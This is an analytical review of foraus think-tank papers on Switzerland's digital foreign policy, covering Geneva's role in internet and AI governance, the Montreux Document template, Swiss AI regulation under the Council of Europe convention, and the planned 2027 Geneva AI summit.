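More tasks for Geneva would mainly mean a larger role for the ITU. China and Russia have long wanted to extend its mandate to the internet and to technologies such as AI. The United States and other Western countries resist this because governments make the decisions in the ITU, whereas these countries prefer the multistakeholder model, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Switzerland also supports that model and helped to establish it. A Swiss official chaired the governments' advisory committee at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, during the negotiations that ended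 direct American oversight in 2016. Switzerland therefore cannot support the most obvious expansion of Geneva's powers without contradicting its own policy and opposing its closest partners. Kohler and colleagues criticise the federal strategies for promoting both a larger role for Geneva and the multistakeholder model without addressing the conflict between them.

The conflict is narrower than it first appears. The FDFA report notes that two other standards organisations in Geneva, the ISO and the IEC, are associations under Swiss law with members largely from the private sector, and that both were working on AI standards. More work for them would strengthen Geneva without giving governments control of the internet. So would strengthening the secretariat of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which the Federal Council also wanted to do. The foraus paper mentions the ISO mainly to describe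 how its networking standard, which many states had backed, lost to the American-designed TCP/IP protocols in the 1990s.

Switzerland had little opportunity to attract more organisations. Most of the relevant UN organisations were already in Geneva. ICANN might look more neutral if it had its headquarters in Switzerland and a host-state agreement protecting it from sanctions, but nobody was trying to move it from the American West Coast.

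The remaining option was new institutions. In the late 1990s, American opposition had blocked an attempt to put a Geneva non-profit in charge of the internet's naming system, and ICANN has since taken on that role. Kohler and colleagues concluded that Geneva's best chance was in emerging technologies, where nobody had yet divided up the work, and they again proposed a scientific panel on AI.

Even there, Geneva has competitors that pay. Germany got a World Health Organization centre for pandemic intelligence in Berlin, and Slovenia a UNESCO research centre on AI in Ljubljana. *Closing the Digital Geneva Gap*, an opinion piece by Kohler and Zahn for the news site Swissinfo, gave two more examples that should worry the Swiss government because the organisations were from Geneva. The UN's computing centre has its headquarters in Geneva, but its largest office by far is now in Valencia, where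 Spain was willing to share the costs. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) put its "delegation for cyberspace" in Luxembourg, apparently because Luxembourg was willing to exempt parts of a data centre from local jurisdiction. When one of the two asked the FDFA in 2020 about a similar offer in Switzerland, it replied that this was technically feasible but needed "political will".

The Valencia and Luxembourg cases, which are in the opinion piece but not in the paper, are the best evidence for the authors' point about political will. They also suggest that "political will" covers two different things, money and legal exemptions. A mapping exercise like the one the authors go on to recommend provides neither money nor exemptions.

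### Montreux as a template

The review proposed that Switzerland repeat the success of the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. Switzerland and the ICRC began talks on these companies in 2006, after their work in Iraq had raised the question of who was responsible for their conduct. Two years later, 17 states agreed on the document. It creates no new law. One part sets out the obligations that states already have when they hire such companies, host them or let them operate on their territory. The other lists good practices, such as licensing and vetting. A code of conduct for the companies followed in 2010, and an association in Geneva now oversees it.

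foraus attributes the success to Switzerland having spotted the issue early and invited those involved to take stock of it. The foundation GESDA, the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, could now do the spotting. The Federal Council and the canton of Geneva created it in 2019 to look ahead at new technologies, but its findings had no clear path into negotiations. Under the foraus proposal, Switzerland would pick at least one emerging field, from GESDA's list or through a public competition, and invite states, companies and others to map it.

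This would be cheap, and it fits the Swiss preference for clarifying existing rules before writing new ones. But the template is poorly suited to AI in general.

One reason is that Switzerland would not have been early even in 2022, since the Federal Council noted that the UN had counted about 160 sets of ethical AI principles by 2020. Another is that a restatement of current law would not give states what they want. According to the FDFA report, the main argument in cybersecurity is over how to interpret existing law, while in AI most participants think that new rules are necessary.

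Governments also had more leverage over private military companies than they have over AI companies, because they were among the military companies' most important customers and could write good practice into their contracts. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and consumers, and they know more about their systems than any ministry does. The Montreux Document was also less multistakeholder than the foraus paper implies, because states adopted it and only consulted industry and civil society. An AI version would need to involve the companies from the beginning, and two years of talks is a long time in this field.

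The template would work best for a narrow question where there is already law to restate. Military AI is the most promising candidate because humanitarian law applies to it, the ICRC knows the subject and the new UN panel's mandate excludes it. But governments have argued about autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, so Switzerland would have to offer something those talks do not.

### The recommendations and later practice

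The paper seems to have had little public response beyond the authors' own piece for Swissinfo. In his foreword to the FDFA's *Aussenpolitische Strategie 2024–2027*, Cassis mentions that think tanks took part in the discussions but does not name foraus. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the paper influenced any later policy that matches its recommendations.

The paper's first recommendation, better coordination, has led to several new bodies, but not the one proposed. As of March 2024, according to the FDFA's *Strategic framework*, the Digitalisation Division led an expert group on digital foreign policy. The foreign policy strategy for 2024–2027 announced a body of state secretaries to prepare difficult decisions about Switzerland's position between Europe, the United States and China. This comes close to the high-level internal exchange recommended in the paper, but it isn't specific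 to technology. In November 2025 the Federal Council (2025) set up an interdepartmental working group on digital sovereignty, led by the defence department in partnership with the FDFA. The group focuses mainly on the security of the federal administration's own digital resources. There is no sign of a Federal Council committee that joins the FDFA with OFCOM's department.

The unit at the centre of the system has lost rank. The FDFA's *Transitional phase and new structure*, from September 2025, describes a Digital and New Tech Policy Section inside the Prosperity and Sustainability Division. The FDFA expects synergies from the change, which has some merit because that division already coordinates with other departments. But Kohler and colleagues had wanted the build-up to continue regardless of who ran which department. Digitalisation was one of four thematic priorities in the foreign policy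 strategy for 2020–2023, but the next strategy places it under democracy and governance. A similar change is under way in the United States, which the paper had listed among the strong competitors, citing its new cyber bureau. The State Department has since been splitting up that bureau, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The clearest step on training, the second recommendation, is a network of "Digital Knots" that the Digitalisation Division was establishing among Swiss missions abroad. It gives some diplomats a digital brief, which is useful, but it does not change how the ministry selects or trains the rest. It is unclear whether the *Concours Diplomatique* now tests any knowledge of technology. The FDFA's AI report found that many national representatives lacked the technical knowledge to develop meaningful rules, and proposed making outside experts available to them.

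The third recommendation was for Switzerland to work out with the UN in Geneva which new powers or institutions it should seek, support them with money or campaigns, and start a process like Montreux. No such process on AI has followed. But the government has taken up the problem behind the Luxembourg example. In its 2026 digital strategy, the Federal Council made the "digital host state" one of three focus themes for the year, led by the FDFA. Switzerland is to help organisations in Geneva with cyber resilience, secure data centres and cloud infrastructure, and work towards bringing important digital actors to the city. The strategy sets no budget for this and does not name the actors, and the Federal Council chooses new focus themes every year.

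## The 2023 papers on AI regulation and Switzerland's role in global AI governance

The 2022 review treated AI mainly as a chance to bring new institutions to Geneva. By the summer of 2023, millions of people were using ChatGPT and the EU was close to passing a general law on AI, so foraus authors turned to regulation. In August, Begley and Guggenbühl wrote their short briefing for the incoming Swiss parliament. In December, Salomé Eggler and Niniane Paeffgen published a policy brief on global AI governance.

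### Questions for a new parliament

Twenty-three foraus authors wrote 14 briefings before Switzerland's federal elections in October 2023, which foraus (2023) also published in a single volume. The briefings cover the foreign policy of the previous four years and the decisions ahead in the 2024–2027 term. The one by Begley and Guggenbühl covers both AI regulation and research funding. They see the same problem in both areas, because the EU's decisions largely determine what Switzerland can do and Switzerland has no vote on them.

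Until 2019, according to the paper, the international debate was about principles. Since then, AI models had grown a thousandfold, and several technology companies had dismissed the ethics teams that were supposed to hold them to their principles. Governments were now negotiating binding rules in the EU and the Council of Europe. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. The Act follows the *Marktortprinzip*, which applies the law of the place where a product is sold, wherever the seller is based, so it would also cover Swiss exporters. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes Switzerland, was drafting a convention on AI. Switzerland took a business-friendly position in those talks, according to the paper, which predicted that politicians would have to debate it.

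The Federal Council thought Switzerland did not need an AI law because existing law already applied. Its reports, guidelines and new competence network for AI had not led to a national strategy. Begley and Guggenbühl ask how Switzerland can help shape international rules without a clear basis for negotiating.

Switzerland can contribute to global AI governance partly by chairing negotiations, as Thomas Schneider of OFCOM did at the Council of Europe. But a chair's main task is to find compromises between other states, which doesn't settle what Switzerland itself wants.

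The briefing sets out two options for the new parliament. Switzerland could be content with the European approach or look for its own. The briefing does not choose between them or list recommendations. It comes closest to a recommendation when it predicts that monitoring, and the expertise it requires, will matter again, especially in sectors essential to national security.

The half of the paper on research funding is more definite. After talks on a framework agreement with the EU failed in 2021, Switzerland lost its place in Horizon Europe, the world's largest research funding programme. The government replaced the money through national schemes but could not replace the networks and prestige. Switzerland also sought partners elsewhere and signed memoranda on research with China in 2016, the United States in 2021 and Britain in 2022, though the Chinese memorandum predates the exclusion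 and so can't have been a substitute for Horizon. The paper warns that working with great powers brings dependence and outside influence. It also notes that the EU uses access to its research programmes as a tool of foreign policy, as Britain found after Brexit.

They expected a return to Horizon Europe to remain a central issue during the parliamentary term, and it did. Switzerland signed an agreement with the EU in November 2025 that restored its association retroactively from the start of that year.

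### A wake-up call

*Globale Gouvernanz Künstlicher Intelligenz und die Rolle der Schweiz*, a brief by Eggler and Paeffgen, came out on 7 December 2023. The foraus press release, *Globale KI-Gouvernanz* (2023), describes it as a wake-up call for Switzerland. Eggler ran a digital centre for the German development agency GIZ. Paeffgen sat on the foraus board and had previously managed the Swiss Digital Initiative.

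Eggler and Paeffgen argued that AI governance had become a confusing patchwork. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, the EU was finishing its AI Act, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Eggler and Paeffgen judged each of these efforts insufficient in some way, whether geographic, technical or legal. Later events support their judgment of at least Biden's order, which Donald Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Bletchley declaration is not binding, and the AI Act is binding but covers only the EU market.

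They also complained that most initiatives follow traditional models of governance made for states, although AI is a technology "like no other" and far more complex. This is less convincing, because complexity alone doesn't show that states are the wrong actors. Governments also regulate aviation and medicines, which are complex too. Companies were already involved in AI governance as well. They attended Bletchley, and GPAI gave outside experts a role from the start. The better argument is that citizens were missing. In January 2024, in Swissinfo's *‘Switzerland could do much more’ on AI global governance*, Eggler said that citizens are most affected by AI systems and had so far gone largely unheard.

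The interview, published shortly before the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, gave the brief some publicity but no independent assessment. Paeffgen argued that Switzerland could mediate between countries with different views of AI, such as the United States and China. Asked whether Davos was competing with Geneva, Paeffgen called the two complementary, because Davos brings in the companies that control the technology. Both authors accepted the criticism that the forum is not inclusive enough. Eggler thought it highly unlikely that a single global instrument would emerge soon.

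### Playing Switzerland's trump cards

The brief identifies six fields of action for Switzerland. In the press release, foraus highlighted four proposals that rely on strengths the country already has.

The first was to make Geneva an international hub for "AI for Good" projects on climate change and the UN's development goals. Within weeks, at Davos in January 2024, the foreign ministry and the two federal institutes of technology launched a similar initiative, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). According to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), ICAIN aims to tackle global challenges with AI systems that are transparent and accessible to all. The foraus brief is very unlikely to have prompted the network, since an international network takes longer than six weeks to prepare. Geneva has also become busier as a meeting place.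 The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) describes a "Geneva Digital Week" in July 2026 that combined the first UN Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society.

Eggler and Paeffgen also propose Geneva as the seat of a possible new international organisation for AI. No such organisation exists, and the UN runs its new scientific panel from New York. The proposal also fits badly with the rest of their argument, because an international organisation with a headquarters and member states is a very traditional form of governance.

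The third proposal was for Geneva and Zurich to use city networks to connect local AI rules with global ones. Cities have relevant experience because they decide whether to use AI in traffic control, policing or welfare offices. At AI for Good in 2026, the Geneva-based Global Cities Hub co-hosted a session for local leaders. But according to the Hub's *Cities at the Centre of AI Governance at ‘AI for Good’*, the session was mostly about how AI can improve cities and public services, rather than how cities' rules might influence global ones.

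The proposal for citizens' assemblies was the most original. In a citizens' assembly, a small group of residents, usually drawn by lot, hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations, which are normally not binding. The paper presents these assemblies as an extension of Swiss direct democracy, but they are quite different from Swiss referendums, in which every voter can take part and the result is binding. Ireland and France are better known for holding national citizens' assemblies.

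French-speaking Switzerland has since held a citizens' deliberation on AI, in which 40 people produced 20 proposals in November 2025. According to EPFL (2025), the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, they deliberated without using AI and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". They didn't want AI to make decisions in their place, and they wanted everyone to be free to choose whether to use it. Their proposals are useful evidence of what people ask for once they have had time to think, and are more specific than the Policy Kitchen list of 2019. But the foraus proposal was about the world's users, and 40 people from one part of Switzerland can't speak for them. A meeting at the UN in Geneva came closer to that aim. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants worked on a "Citizen's Track" that would connect public discussions in many places to the official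 process on AI governance. The foraus press release does not address the harder question of whether governments would act on the results.

### A treaty instead of a general AI law

Paeffgen said in the press release that there was no urgency in Switzerland about technology policy. But two weeks earlier, on 22 November 2023, the Federal Council had ordered an overview of possible approaches to AI regulation that would take account of both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. This was the first real response to the question Begley and Guggenbühl had put to the new parliament.

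OFCOM delivered the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) on 12 February 2025, and the Federal Council decided the same day to ratify the convention and forgo a general AI law. Switzerland would amend existing laws sector by sector where possible, and limit rules for all sectors to central questions of fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, such as industry commitments, would supplement the law. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025.

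The convention is a framework treaty that sets goals for states and lets them decide how to meet those goals. States must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. This includes ensuring transparency and oversight, giving affected people ways to complain, and assessing risks and impacts. The rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

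Because the convention gives each government a choice on how to treat companies, a country could ratify it and place few new duties on private firms, or use it as the basis for extensive regulation. Switzerland's signature therefore did not settle how strictly it would regulate companies, and the debate that Begley and Guggenbühl expected over the business-friendly position has moved to the implementing law.

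The Federal Office of Justice's legal analysis for the overview found that Swiss law applies fully to AI, but that ratification would require changes, and that some changes would be needed in any case to meet the challenges of AI. The government then held a participatory working day on implementing the convention, the *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*. Its programme lists nine topics, including impact assessments, red lines, automated decisions about individuals, and supervision. The participant list, dated 27 October 2025, includes people from Google, Microsoft, the Zurich cantonal bank, several cantons, universities and federal offices, as well as a member of parliament, Katja Christ (Swiss government 2025). Companies therefore had a say at an early stage, as Eggler and Paeffgen wanted, although an invited working day falls well short of their citizens' assembly.

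The Federal Council gave the justice department until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for public consultation. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and both chambers must agree on it. Opponents can then demand a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. New rules are therefore unlikely to take effect before 2028, more than four years after the Federal Council ordered its overview.

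### Sector by sector, or with the EU

The EU's AI Act works quite differently from the convention. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet detailed requirements, including managing risks, keeping technical documentation and allowing for human oversight. The Act also has transparency rules for chatbots and separate duties for companies that develop general-purpose models.

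Supporters of the sectoral approach point out that Switzerland has no legal vacuum to fill. Most Swiss laws are technology-neutral, so a ban on discrimination or a rule on medical safety applies whether or not AI is involved. OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), a survey of regulatory activity across sectors, found the laws generally well placed to deal with AI for this reason, though with some gaps. Financial or medical regulators also know their fields better than a new AI authority would. The business federation economiesuisse, which can be expected to prefer lighter rules, welcomed the decision of February 2025, called many Swiss laws already "AI-ready" and wanted only selective improvements. The EU has also had doubts about its own rules, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing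 the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The first argument for alignment is trade. A Swiss company that sells an AI product in the EU must comply with the Act anyway, and different Swiss rules would add to its costs. The FDFA had already warned in its 2022 report that too large a gap between national and international law would make it harder for Switzerland to connect to international markets and supply chains. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, by Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), the federal overview also set access to relevant markets as one of the goals of regulation. With equivalent rules, Switzerland could ask the EU to recognise Swiss safety checks on AI products, so that companies would not have to repeat them. People in Switzerland would also get the same protection as their neighbours.

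One serious weakness of the trade argument is that equivalent rules do not guarantee recognition. Switzerland adapted its medical device law to the EU's, but after the framework agreement failed in 2021, the EU declined to update the mutual recognition arrangement for these devices, and Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market. If Switzerland had copied the AI Act, it would have taken on the costs immediately, while the main benefit would have depended on a political decision in Brussels. That risk is smaller now that relations have improved.

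The sectoral approach therefore looks reasonable for AI in banking, medicine or transport, but it is weakest on general-purpose models. A single chatbot can give medical, legal and financial advice, and no sectoral regulator is responsible for the model behind it. EU law will probably give Swiss users some protection, since large developers are unlikely to build a less careful version for a market of nine million people. But Swiss authorities can't enforce EU law, and they would have little influence if a company decided to treat Swiss users differently. A good test of the draft law will be whether it makes anyone responsible for such models.

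### Was the window closing?

In December 2023 Eggler said that the window of opportunity was closing quickly because more and more states were claiming leadership on AI. Twenty months earlier, the FDFA had argued in its 2022 report that the early stage of international talks gave Switzerland a chance to help shape the rules.

It would have been more accurate to speak of several windows. Switzerland never had a vote on the AI Act, and EU negotiators reached a political agreement on it within days of the foraus brief. The Council of Europe talks stayed open until spring 2024, and Switzerland made good use of them as chair. The chance to host a major AI summit came later. Britain, South Korea, France and India each hosted one first, which fits Eggler's point about competition but did not prevent a Swiss summit. Schneider told the Delhi summit on 20 February 2026 that Geneva would host the next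 one, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). It is due on 21 and 22 June 2027.

On the whole, the warning was right about competition and too pessimistic about timing. Such warnings are hard to test because an author can credit any later success to their influence. But when this brief appeared, the government already had a mandate for its regulatory overview and held the chair of the treaty talks.

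The government's reasons for holding the summit are close to those in the foraus papers. In an internal paper since published by a Swiss transparency website, OFCOM (2026) argued that a summit could draw on Geneva's expertise and strengthen the city, which it thought particularly important during the crisis of international organisations. It also wanted to show Switzerland's contribution to AI, including the language model that the federal institutes of technology were training. Promoting Geneva is a legitimate aim, but a summit can do that without changing any rules. *Genf als Bühne*, an interview with Schneider by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), adds two more ambitions, to mediate fairly between the large power blocs and to present the Swiss sectoral approach to the world, although the legislative timetable means that approach will probably still be a draft.

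foraus itself returned to the subject in July 2025 with a blog post, *Break the silos, Bridge the gap* (2025). It is more modest than the brief of 2023. Instead of a new global architecture, it proposes that Switzerland look for issues on which the United States, the EU and China already partly agree and that a UN agency in Geneva also works on. Switzerland would then bring the agency's specialists together with the officials who enforce technology laws, beginning at the 2027 summit. The invitation should not go only to regulators' international relations staff, because they do not apply the laws.

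The post's example is the protection of minors online. The US Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law on age checks for pornographic websites (the post cites the Second Amendment, but the case was about the First), and the European Commission had opened investigations into such sites. In Geneva, a side event at the World Health Assembly had discussed the effects of online platforms on teenagers' mental health, but most attendees of the assembly are health specialists with little or no power over platforms. The idea is practical and would cost little, but it depends on American officials being willing to compare notes with the EU on platform rules, which Washington has strongly criticised. The post also urges Switzerland to adopt its own platform rules. The Federal Council had postponed its draft that April, probably to avoid antagonising the United States, according to the post. The government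 opened a consultation on such a law in October 2025.

Others want the summit to be more open than its predecessors. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports on a consultation in which respondents called for events in several regions beforehand, structured online participation, ways for citizens to contribute and a stronger role for the Global South. They also wanted the organisers to be transparent about how they set the agenda and choose participants. Eggler and Paeffgen made similar demands in 2023. The organisers have to meet these demands well before June 2027, while citizens can still influence the agenda.
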